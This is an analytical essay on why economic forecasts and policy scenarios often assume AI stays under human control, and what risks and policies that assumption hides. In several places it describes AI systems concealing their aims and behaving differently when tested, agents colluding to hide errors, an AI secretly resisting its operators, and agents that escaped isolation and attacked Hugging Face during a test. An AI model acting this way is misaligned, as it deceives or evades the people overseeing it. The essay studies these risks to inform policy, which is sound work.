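A sales motive isn't necessary for this omission. The OECD's capability scenarios and Epoch AI's growth model don't vary how controllable AI is, although neither organization makes its living by installing AI in companies. GO-Science does vary it, perhaps because the UK government has to deal with accidents that affect the public. These cases are too few to show why the omission occurs. A sales motive probably influences which risks the consultancies emphasize, but other causes would have to explain the rest.

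### The firms' own explanation

The firms say they write about what their clients need to decide. Deloitte describes its first set of futures as a selection relevant to enterprises, not a comprehensive one. In a letter presenting the 2050 scenarios, BCG acknowledges that extreme outcomes could happen but calls them "tail risks" that should not anchor a company's strategy. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, says its task is to identify what is probable and discount what is highly unlikely. In BCG (2026), the press release for the scenarios, Lang complains that people too often frame the future as either collapse or abundance.

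Presenting AI as a manageable tool is reasonable in a three-year plan for choosing software. An insurer deciding whether to automate its claims department can't do much about superintelligence, so a consultant who spent most of the project on it would be wasting the client's money.

The defense is less convincing for BCG's own scenarios, which cover 25 years. If the chance of a serious loss of control were 1 in 200 each year (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 1.5% over three years, which many companies would reasonably ignore, but about 12% over 25 years. Lang and colleagues call such shocks "not very likely" but give no probability, so a reader can't tell whether the risk is small for one year or for the whole period.

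Climate change is a problem for both the firms' account and the commercial one. No client can stop global warming or escape it by selling more, yet PwC deducts the damage from its growth figures and BCG includes warming in its scenarios. They do so because companies can still prepare, for example by moving a warehouse or finding a second supplier. Companies can prepare for losing control of AI in much the same way, and BCG already recommends technology that a company can replace or isolate as conditions change. A client deciding in 2027 whether to keep people who can run the payroll without AI would benefit from knowing how long its AI agents might have to stay switched off.

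## Why governments and economists leave control out

Neither the OECD nor a finance ministry has AI projects to sell, but much official and academic work on AI also assumes that people will stay in control of it. Offices may leave control out because of the question they have to answer or because many people must accept their text. Economists may leave it out because it doesn't fit the kind of model they know how to solve. The writers may also think the assumption is correct. Some evidence supports each explanation, but most of it is circumstantial.

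### Mandates

A labor ministry that commissions a study of AI wants to know about jobs. If another office handles AI safety, it seems sensible to leave the question of whether AI stays controllable to that office.

The UK health department's adaptation of the government's AI scenarios shows how this happens. According to the case study GO-Science published, the department thought the strategic question for health and care was how the UK "deploys, governs, and captures value from" advanced AI. It examined each scenario through eight lenses, including workforce, patient experience and competitive positioning. None of the eight is about whether AI systems would do what hospital staff told them to do. The department must have known about this problem, because one of the scenarios it kept has a misaligned AI running critical systems.

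A mandate can also be a reason to include control. GO-Science prepared its first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and it listed controllability as an uncertainty from the start.

Dividing the work causes trouble when a problem belongs partly to both offices. Hobbs and colleagues had help from the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, so they presumably knew that the report would cover loss of control. But safety reports rarely estimate lost output and growth forecasts rarely consider safety, so neither may cover the economic cost of losing control. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* makes a similar complaint about security policy and lists AI labs losing control of a model among the threats.

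### Drafts that many people must accept

International organizations circulate their drafts widely. In the OECD's capability paper, Hobbs and colleagues thank the delegations of nine countries, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the UK. Each extra reader might object to a contentious passage, but the credits don't show what anyone asked to change.

According to an OECD summary of an expert meeting in September 2023, several experts suggested keeping the group's consensus general, because the specifics of AI's impacts tend to divide people. The OECD said it would show members drafts of future publications to help ensure that everyone could agree it had described debates fairly. Experts disagree sharply about loss of control, so a text that avoids it should be easier to agree on.

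The OECD also filtered what went into its scenarios. Experts scored 131 possible risks, benefits and solutions from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could do about them. The scenarios drew on items in the top 20% for importance and the top half of the actionability scale. A risk that scored 9 for importance and 3 for actionability would have been left out. A permanent loss of control could easily get scores like these. Some experts asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability doesn't mean low priority.

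Even after the filter, the list of undesirable futures included a lack of technical tools for safe AI and a lack of governance for high-risk models. These materials were prepared for a 2023 workshop, not for the 2026 paper.

The UK scenarios are evidence against consensus drafting as a general explanation for leaving control out. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to the workshops for the 2026 set, which still includes a scenario in which AI secretly resists its operators. Perhaps it is easier for departments of one government to agree than for nine countries. It may also have helped that the UK document is "not a statement of policy", but the OECD paper has a similar disclaimer.

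### The official future

Scenario planners use the term "official future" for the future an organization takes for granted. Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell, popularized the term in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). A finance ministry's official future might be that AI raises productivity a little, firms take a decade to adopt it, and retraining helps most of the people who lose their jobs. Officials can argue about the numbers for months without noticing their shared assumption that AI will do what people tell it to do.

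Review doesn't necessarily expose a missing discussion of control, because reviewers often share the same assumptions and mostly comment on what they are shown. The UK health department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check that its scenarios were "credible and complete". By then it had assumed that AI would be highly capable and had chosen three scenarios. An interviewee who wanted to discuss losing control of less capable AI would have had to challenge the framework, which is harder than correcting a detail.

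News coverage and short summaries can also leave out failures of control that the original scenarios include. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article for civil servants, describes the Open Frontier scenario as a world of widespread malicious use. Like GO-Science's own short summaries, it doesn't mention the scenario's operators who lose control of their AI agents.

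Foresight teams may also cut a scenario because they fear readers will dismiss it. For its first set of scenarios, GO-Science counted one as plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt it could happen. A test like this favors futures that most experts can already imagine, and it may exclude others that a minority has good arguments for.

But GO-Science also wanted scenarios that felt "stretching and, in some cases, uncomfortable", and it deliberately left out any that were largely benign. When it tested the 2023 scenarios on members of the public, in a small and hurried exercise, participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities and considered safety more important than capability. At the OECD meeting, some experts complained that AI safety was scoring well partly because it is easy to grasp.

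### What a standard model can handle

Economists have a technical reason to assume control. In a standard growth model, a household decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest. It tries to maximize

well-being this year + *β* × well-being next year + *β*² × well-being the year after, and so on,

where *β* measures patience and might be 0.96. Two assumptions make this manageable. The household's preferences stay the same, so the economist can compare one year with another. Its property is also secure, so whatever it invests will still belong to it next year.

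Economists have also long taken people's wants as given. Lionel Robbins's well-known 1932 definition describes economics as the study of how people use scarce means to pursue given ends.

An AI with its own aims could break both assumptions, and the economist would have to specify those aims and how the AI bargains or fights with people. Each choice could reverse the result, and there are hardly any data to guide it. A referee could reasonably ask why the paper made these choices and not others.

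A simple risk of losing control is much easier to include. Suppose there is a fixed probability *h* each year that control fails for good, and well-being after that counts as zero. The household then multiplies next year's well-being by

*β* × (1 − *h*)

instead of *β*. With a yearly risk of 1%, the weight falls from 0.96 to about 0.95, and the model is no harder to solve. Tractability therefore explains why economists seldom model what a misaligned AI would do. It's a poor excuse for leaving out the chance of a disaster, at least in models that already have a household planning for the future.

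### What journals accept

Growiec, one of the economists who model an AI takeover, says papers on transformative AI are very hard to publish because reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups and editors prefer to avoid risk. In his experience, journals accept small changes to established models much more easily.

This is one person's testimony. Growiec has proposed replacing the categories of capital and labor with hardware and software, so he is more likely than most to have met this resistance. Authors also can't easily tell whether a journal rejected their paper for being unusual or for being unconvincing.

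In 2024, the prominent journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published two clear counterexamples, Jones's paper on the risk of extinction and Acemoglu and Lensman's on adopting dangerous technologies slowly. But Jones and Acemoglu were already famous, and both papers use standard mathematics to analyze an unfamiliar danger. The papers are therefore compatible with a narrower version of Growiec's claim, that journals will accept papers about a disaster but resist papers that introduce a new kind of economic actor. A count of submissions and rejections would be better evidence than his experience or these two papers.

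Journals also have little influence on budget offices and ministries, which publish their own forecasts. Reviewers could affect those forecasts only indirectly, through the models government economists learned and the papers they cite.

### What economists expect from AI

Governments and economists may leave control out simply because they believe AI will stay weak or controllable, in which case none of the explanations above is needed.

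Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, provide the best evidence on this. They surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
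| Slow | Help people, and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Do almost all such jobs that take five days, and manage complex business roles | 47% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14% |

Most of these economists therefore don't expect AI to surpass people by 2030, which supports the belief explanation. But they still expect it to improve. The AI in the moderate scenario is roughly comparable to the AI in Open Frontier, which can complete programming tasks that take people days. GO-Science considers it plausible that operators would sometimes lose control of such systems.

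The economists also forecast growth under the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% under their own expectations about AI. Low expectations of AI can't explain the 3.5% figure, because the question fixes what AI can do. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement between experts' long-run forecasts came from different views about the economic effects of very capable AI, rather than how fast it will arrive.

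The survey doesn't show that the economists considered losing control and thought it unlikely. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%. A range like this leaves out the worst 10% of outcomes, so an economist who saw an 8% chance of economic collapse could still have given that range honestly. A median is even less sensitive to small risks.

The survey's instructions may also have discouraged respondents from thinking about control. AI counted as having a capability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Reliability isn't the same as control, but an economist told to imagine AI as dependable as a person could reasonably ignore misbehavior.

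The Forecasting Research Institute's web summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some of the economists surveyed named existential risk from AI as a possible extreme outcome, alongside war and the collapse of society. These respondents, at least, didn't leave control out because they were unaware of the risk. The survey closed about five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so some answers might be different now.

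### When a low probability is a good reason

A 2023 UK government paper reports that many experts considered an existential catastrophe from AI "highly unlikely". For one to happen, AI systems would need to outpace safety measures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. If each of these had a 20% chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be 0.8%. But a system able to do the first would probably be better at the other two. If that raised the chance of each of those two to 60%, the combined chance would be about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show how sensible people could make similar judgments and still disagree about whether the risk is negligible.

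A low probability of losing control is a better reason to leave the question out of a central forecast, such as CBO's, than out of a scenario set, which is supposed to test plans against unlikely futures too. GO-Science included controllability in its first set, while acknowledging that many experts thought existential risk very unlikely. Economists may therefore leave control out largely because they think losing it is unlikely, but that belief doesn't fully explain why a foresight team would do the same.

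### Whether the AI Security Institute made the difference

The UK scenarios include loss of control, possibly because the 2026 project team had a member from the AI Security Institute.

But GO-Science had already included controllability in the 2023 set, which it prepared for the summit where the UK launched the institute. The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, could have had some influence, but the summit's focus on safety seems a more likely cause. The institute may have had more effect on how the 2026 set presents control. It changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025, and GO-Science later made the same change to its axis, though this could be a coincidence.

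Contact with the institute isn't enough to get control into a paper. Jonas Sandbrink, a member of the institute's staff, was one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD's capability paper, yet the paper has no axis for control. As an interviewee, he answered questions that a member of the project team could have helped choose.

Some of the same people also worked on very different documents. Hobbs drafted the OECD paper and later advised on or reviewed the UK scenarios. Cass-Beggs was in the OECD's expert group in 2023 and later helped run the Canadian exercise that made controllability a separate variable. Neither decided everything in these documents, but the overlap suggests that the task and the institution matter as well as the participants' beliefs.

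### How to tell the causes apart

Several causes could be at work in one document, and a finished report seldom shows which. Drafts, discarded scenarios and direct questions to the authors would be more useful:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The same staff cover control when their instructions mention safety | They leave it out even with a broad remit |
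| Consensus drafting | An early draft covers control, and the passage disappears after comments | The first draft never mentioned it |
| Plausibility | The team discarded a loss-of-control scenario because readers might dismiss it | Nobody proposed one, or the team found a real contradiction in it |
| Tractability | Economists include the risk once they have a simple method | They ignore methods that add only one number |
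| Publication | Working papers cover control, but the journal versions drop it | Authors leave it out of work that no journal will review |
| Belief | Asked privately, authors give control a very high chance of holding | They see a substantial risk but leave it out of forecasts meant to reflect all risks |

An official future is harder to test for, because people can't report an assumption they haven't noticed. One method would be to split people into two groups and ask both for a growth forecast that includes all risks, but have the second group estimate the chance of losing control of AI first. If the second group's average forecast was much lower, the first group had probably not been thinking about control.

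With two more questions, Karger and colleagues' survey could test economists' beliefs directly. It could ask how likely people are to lose control of AI in the rapid scenario, and what growth economists would expect if that happened. An economist who answered 0.1% would have a straightforward reason for leaving control out, but one who answered 10% and expected output to halve would need a different reason.

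## Which risks and policies drop out of view

Governments use scenarios to choose policies and decide which warning signs to watch for. If every scenario assumes that AI stays controllable, governments may not plan for losing control of it.

### From scenario to policy

The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* describes a way to test policies in about two hours. Officials split into one group per scenario. Each group imagines its scenario has come true and rates every policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification. Policies that work in every scenario can go ahead, and those that work in only some can become contingency plans. Officials should revise any that work in none. The groups may not change a scenario to make a policy work better.

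Suppose a labor ministry asks four groups of officials to rate policies, each under a different scenario, and AI does what the ministry wants in all four. One proposal is for staff to practice paying benefits without AI every year. All four groups will probably rate it as redundant. Officials can't ask what would happen if the AI agents stopped following instructions, because the rules forbid changing the scenario. The exercise is therefore worse for the policy than no test at all, because it produces four ratings against it.

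Planners choose warning signs through the same exercise. DPMC, the department that supports New Zealand's prime minister and cabinet, recommends it to identify which outside events should trigger a change of policy and how to monitor them. The labor ministry would probably track job vacancies and the spread of AI. It would have no reason to count how often staff had to stop an AI agent, so it might not notice that events no longer matched its scenarios.

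Some useful policies would survive because they can be justified on other grounds. The ministry might pay for the practice because it fears power cuts or cyberattacks, and staff could use the same skills if they lost control of the agents. Research on detecting hidden aims in AI systems is harder to justify in this way.

### What the scenarios leave out

At least four kinds of harm disappear if control can't fail:

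| Missing risk | Policy that may go untested | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems conceal their aims | Approving systems on the basis of test results | Systems behave differently when they recognize a test |
| Failures spread across many agents | Having AI agents check each other's work | Agents communicate in ways nobody authorized |
| Developers cut back safety work in a race | Subsidizing a national AI company to move faster | Shorter testing periods before release |
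| Gradual disempowerment | Replacing wages with payments from the state | AI systems spend more money without supervision |

Any policy that relies on tests is vulnerable to AI systems that conceal their aims. A government might license systems that pass a safety test. This works as long as they behave the same way afterward, but models that can recognize a test might not.

Safeguards can be much weaker than they look when several agents fail together. In both of GO-Science's scenarios with slow AI progress, agents plan together, delegate tasks and check each other's work. Suppose three agents check a payment system and each misses 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one serious error in 1,000. But all three could miss one in ten if they share a weakness or cooperate to hide errors, and testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal this.

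Assuming that people will stay in control also makes a race to develop AI look less dangerous. According to the OECD, companies and countries may put speed ahead of safety and release systems without enough testing. If control were certain, the main harm would be faulty products, and the country that came second would seem to be the obvious loser.

### How gradual disempowerment works

The World Economic Forum cited *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) when it warned about a slow loss of human influence. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. That need gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had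 it.

In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore do much of the work and decide much of what the economy produces. If AI replaced their labor, most would lose their main source of income and the power to strike. Companies that kept people closely involved in decisions would be slower than competitors and might have to give up that oversight or go out of business.

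Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, and people can refuse. Suppose a government raises $80 billion of its $100 billion in revenue from workers. If a tenth of them stopped working for a year, it would lose about $8 billion. If $90 billion later came from AI profits and only $10 billion from workers, the same stoppage would cost it about $1 billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

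Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas have always needed people to spread them, and very harmful ideas tended to weaken the communities that held them. AI systems could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people.

When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby against limits on AI. A universal income would make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the government. This dependence complicates the advice of growth economists such as Restrepo, who suggests sharing the returns from computing power.

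Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions. A forecaster could therefore correctly conclude that firms can direct their AI and still miss the problem. GDP might also be growing quickly. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

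*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this process to everyday use of chatbots. A person who defers to AI doesn't necessarily lose anything, but may end up with a distorted picture of reality or with judgments that aren't really their own. If teams of people and AI that work this way still outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work could reflect values that people wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

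Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change with indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how hard laws are for people to understand. They propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would gain by evading them. They say nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping the process.

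### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that people would still own the companies and data centers, so capital income could replace their wages, and that governments could tax any AI systems that earned money of their own. The essay expects extreme inequality, but not a loss of power for everyone. It finds it hard to see why the few people running the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power if their AI advisers warned them truthfully. It estimates that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

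This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It is much less reassuring for a labor ministry, because most of the people it serves don't own data centers. Ownership may not protect the owners either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

The essay also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, perhaps with help from AI. That depends on whether people notice while votes, strikes and protests still work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loss of influence becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to recover it. Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead that far. Handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even be an improvement, since human leaders can be selfish and incompetent.

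The essay is more sympathetic when it tries to build a stronger version of the argument, in which AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. They flatter their users and play down long-term dangers, and people come to accept that AI spends some resources on its own goals. Companies that sell more truthful AI keep only a shrinking minority of customers.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that could correct it, such as political movements and open conflict. People also respond to what they expect, so fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank.

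Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-assisted surveillance and policing could make resistance ineffective, but they say little about how it might succeed. The 2026 campaigns to slow AI development are some evidence for Jedlička's view, although most seem aimed at dangerous AI systems rather than a gradual loss of influence.

### The OECD's ten risks and ten actions

An OECD project from 2023 and 2024 is an example of policy advice that treats control of AI as uncertain. According to the OECD, more than 65 experts helped to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) then selected ten of each as priorities.

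The OECD's ten priority risks include misaligned objectives, race dynamics and accidents in critical systems. The OECD gives a mild example of misalignment, an AI system that reviews job applications and repeats past discrimination, but adds that more autonomous systems could make misalignment catastrophic.

The ten priority actions depend on control to different degrees:

| If people were certain to keep control | Priority actions |
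|---|---|
| Much of the purpose would disappear | Fund AI safety research; reduce race dynamics |
| The action would still be useful, but could do less | Clarify liability; require disclosure; manage risks throughout a system's life |
| The purpose would be mostly the same | Ban harmful uses; prepare workers; strengthen civil society; prevent excessive concentration of power; target particular benefits |

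Only the alignment part of the safety research depends entirely on doubts about control. Without those doubts, other safety research could still make AI more reliable, and an agreement to reduce racing could still prevent faulty products, but the case for a finance ministry to fund either would be much weaker.

The OECD doesn't apply its own list of risks to its economic claims. Its summary gives estimates of AI's benefits ranging from a 1% rise in global GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades. These estimates include no deduction for misalignment or accidents, so even a good list of risks may not change the numbers that a ministry uses. In its advice on preparing workers, the OECD recommends more thought about advanced AI that displaces labor, but not about AI that employers can't direct.

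The OECD's next project was narrower. In June 2024, the leaders of the expert group suggested work that would explain the sides of the debate over loss of control. By November, according to the OECD, the discussion had settled on scenarios for AI capabilities and for AI's effects on particular sectors. Emerj, a research firm whose chief executive attended, reported in *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* that most participants were hesitant to make loss of control a near-term priority. The capability scenarios that Hobbs and colleagues published in 2026 fit the November plan and didn't vary misalignment, which had been a priority risk a little over a year earlier.

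### Proposals to slow, limit or inspect AI

In the second half of 2026, AI company employees, executives and members of Congress proposed new restrictions on AI development. Most of these would be hard to justify if AI were certain to stay under human direction.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. President Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. Pacing tools might meet that condition, but only if China also used them.

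In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside leading AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means companies shaping rules to benefit themselves.

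The case for a waiting period between models depends on whether a forecast assumes that AI stays controllable. In RAND's comparison of AI tools and agents, a month's delay costs about 5% of a year's GDP. At that rate, waiting 60 to 90 days would cost 10% to 15%, although a wait between models would probably cost less than the delay RAND studied. RAND's model assumes safe AI, so its estimate leaves out the value of finding a dangerous flaw in time.

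OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in November, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. An economist who assumed that AI stays controllable would object to the limits themselves, on the grounds that they hold back the most productive systems for no reason.

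The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argues that it would criminalize AI that already exists. Three years earlier, experts advising the OECD also seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful, and they were more favorable to controlled releases, according to the *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024).

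Some evaluators already work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. The main weakness of these arrangements is that the companies can remove some information from the published reports. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a November assessment of AI research, saying it could help other developers move faster. If control were certain, evaluators could still look for ways that people might misuse AI, but they would have much less reason to watch how a company's own agents behave.

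### How familiar policies change

Doubts about control also affect policies that seem to have little to do with AI safety, such as retraining. Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers who each handle ten claims a day, and it retrains 180 of them for other jobs after buying AI agents. If it has to switch the agents off for ten working days, the remaining 20 caseworkers can handle 2,000 of the 20,000 claims that arrive, and the other 18,000 have to wait. Retraining may still be the right choice, but the office should keep more people practised at handling claims than its normal workload requires.

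Waiting to see which skills turn out to be necessary may not work. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and firms to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will replace them, possibly years before it does. A government might therefore have to pay people to learn work that AI already does more cheaply.

Subsidies for adopting AI can also change from helpful to harmful. In this invented example, full adoption raises national income by 10%, half adoption raises it by 5%, and losing control reduces it by 50%:

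| | Half adoption | Full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain if control can't fail | 5% | 10% |
| Expected gain if the chance of losing control rises from 1% to 2% | 4.45% | 8.8% |
| Expected gain if the chance rises from 2% to 15% | 3.9% | 1% |

If there is no risk of losing control of AI, a subsidy that takes a country from half to full adoption doubles the gain. If adoption raises that risk only a little, the subsidy is still worthwhile, but if the risk rises sharply, the subsidy removes about three-quarters of the expected gain. A ministry therefore needs to know which uses of AI add most to the risk. Subsidizing software that drafts letters is probably much safer than subsidizing agents that run power grids.

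Agreements to slow down a national AI race can serve a country's own interests if racing makes a loss of control more likely. The winner may end up with a system it can't direct, and the harm may spread to countries that never took part. This reason to slow down also drops out of view when a forecast treats control as certain, because each country then gains by moving faster, whatever its rivals do.

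It could still be a mistake for one country to slow down alone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies might end up being those whose people have the least influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more optimistic view of the chances of an agreement, because only a few countries and companies lead AI development and AI could help them negotiate.

### Whether finance and labor ministries use safety research

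A ministry could reasonably leave these risks to specialists, as long as it used their findings. More specialist work is available now than a few years ago. Apollo Research wrote in 2025 that loss of control was getting more attention from policymakers in the United States and Europe, and that several recent legal frameworks addressed it.

Economic officials also appear to come into contact with this work. The UK Treasury, for example, contributed to GO-Science's 2026 scenarios. The OECD's experts on AI futures have discussed holding a workshop with the OECD's program on AI, work and skills. Senior officials have also used the experts' scenarios, which were a key input to a meeting on AI governance held by the OECD's Global Strategy Group.

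None of these examples shows a finance or labor ministry changing a forecast, a budget or a training program because people might lose control of AI.

The UK government has more economic work under way in its Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute. GO-Science mentions this work when it discusses uncertainty about how capability affects adoption, and how automation affects jobs, productivity and growth. It doesn't list control among these uncertainties, although the same document has an axis for it. The economists could still include control, since the institute hadn't opened when GO-Science published the scenarios in June.

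People close to the safety research have noticed the gap. According to the OECD, when Yoshua Bengio presented a draft of the international report on AI safety to its experts in November 2024, they said governments needed ways to bring such findings into policymaking. Ministries may do more in private than they publish, because budget risks and contingency plans are often confidential. A published forecast with a second set of figures for an economy in which firms have to withdraw their AI agents would be much better evidence than a list of workshop participants.

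## When holding control fixed is a fair choice

Forecasters have to hold something fixed, because a finance ministry that published an extra set of figures for every danger would soon have more than anyone could use. Ten factors with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations. Holding human control of AI fixed can be a reasonable choice, depending more on what the forecast is for than on how likely people are to keep control.

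### Every study fixes something

An actuary who forecasts pension costs usually assumes there will be no world war. Nobody takes this as a denial that wars happen. Readers already know about them, and the actuary has nothing useful to add.

An economist who knows a lot about labor markets and little about AI safety is in a similar position. Suppose this economist published only the 7% expected gain from the earlier example, which combines a 10% gain under control, a 50% loss without it and a 5% chance of losing control. A reader who thinks the chance is 20% can't do much with the 7%, because it assumes the economist's 5%. If the economist published the 10% gain and the 50% loss separately, the reader could calculate 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, which is a loss of 2%. Even the 10% alone is more useful than the 7%, since safety specialists could estimate the loss and its probability.

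A conditional projection can be useful even if its condition probably won't hold. Suppose a government is choosing between two taxes on computing power, and neither would collect anything if people lost control of AI. The choice then matters only if people keep control, so the right study to use is one that assumes they do, even if the chance of that is just 10%.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of losing control, expected output is (1 − *p*) times output under control plus *p* times output after a loss of control. If two policies have the same *p* and the same output after a loss of control, the gap between their expected outputs is (1 − *p*) times the gap under control. The policy with higher output under control therefore has higher expected output for any *p* below 1, and the economist can rank the two without estimating *p*.

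Holding control fixed is roughly fair for many tax questions, but not for retraining, because an office where some caseworkers have kept up their skills will cope better if it has to switch off its AI agents.

### RAND's reasons for separating growth from alignment

Sytsma, whose RAND model compares economies that use AI tools with economies that use AI agents, gives three reasons for assuming that the agents are aligned. First, policymakers weighing the gains from agents against the dangers need an estimate of the gains. Second, the assumption biases the comparison in a known direction, toward agents, because the case for tools gets stronger if nobody can align agents reliably. Third, growth and alignment are separate questions that are easier to assess one at a time.

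The best of these reasons is that the bias runs in a known direction, which makes the estimate an upper bound on the gains. An upper bound helps people who argue for caution, because agents that look only moderately attractive when perfectly safe will look worse once any danger is included. Sytsma describes the analysis as the benefits side of a cost-benefit comparison and adds that even a small probability of catastrophe might justify holding AI back. The assumption also appears just after the headline growth figures in the summary, so a hurried reader will probably see both.

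The claim that growth and alignment are separate questions is weaker. Growth in the model can take off when agents start to multiply themselves, and such a fast-growing population would probably be harder to supervise. The two questions can't be separated at all in Sytsma's estimate of the cost of delay, because people could use the delay to make agents safer.

### The argument that control is manageable

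A forecaster can also argue that AI is likely to stay controllable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a well-known version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They think people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies.

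Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from how much power it has. On their account, rising capability leads to a loss of control only if the system also gains power over the world. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent a system from gaining that power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the power away from the system. They suggest giving each system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and using simpler, more reliable AI to monitor it. They also recommend circuit breakers like the ones regulators introduced after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

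They expect companies to notice dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Careless companies may also lose out. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that control methods suit AI close to the human level, where they can gain time, but that they won't contain systems far more capable than people. It compares this to the difference between ordinary computer security and espionage. Good passwords will keep out most hackers, but the CIA also has to worry about whether its own employees are spies.

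The two sides also disagree about how careful people will be. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and expect problems like this to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and says most of this use bypassed institutions.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives each side some support. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a failure to be discovered. But OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated during the test and failed to do so.

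A forecaster who borrows the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* also has to accept its other predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking it. This fits Arnon's modest productivity projections well, but not a growth model in which AI does all the work, because nobody in that economy has the jobs that keep AI under control. They also say they describe the median outcome and leave out military AI, so their essay is poor support for ignoring the worst tenth of outcomes.

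### Whether anyone can estimate the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the weighted sum itself. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. They argue that nobody has comparable records or models for AI catastrophes, so experts' estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

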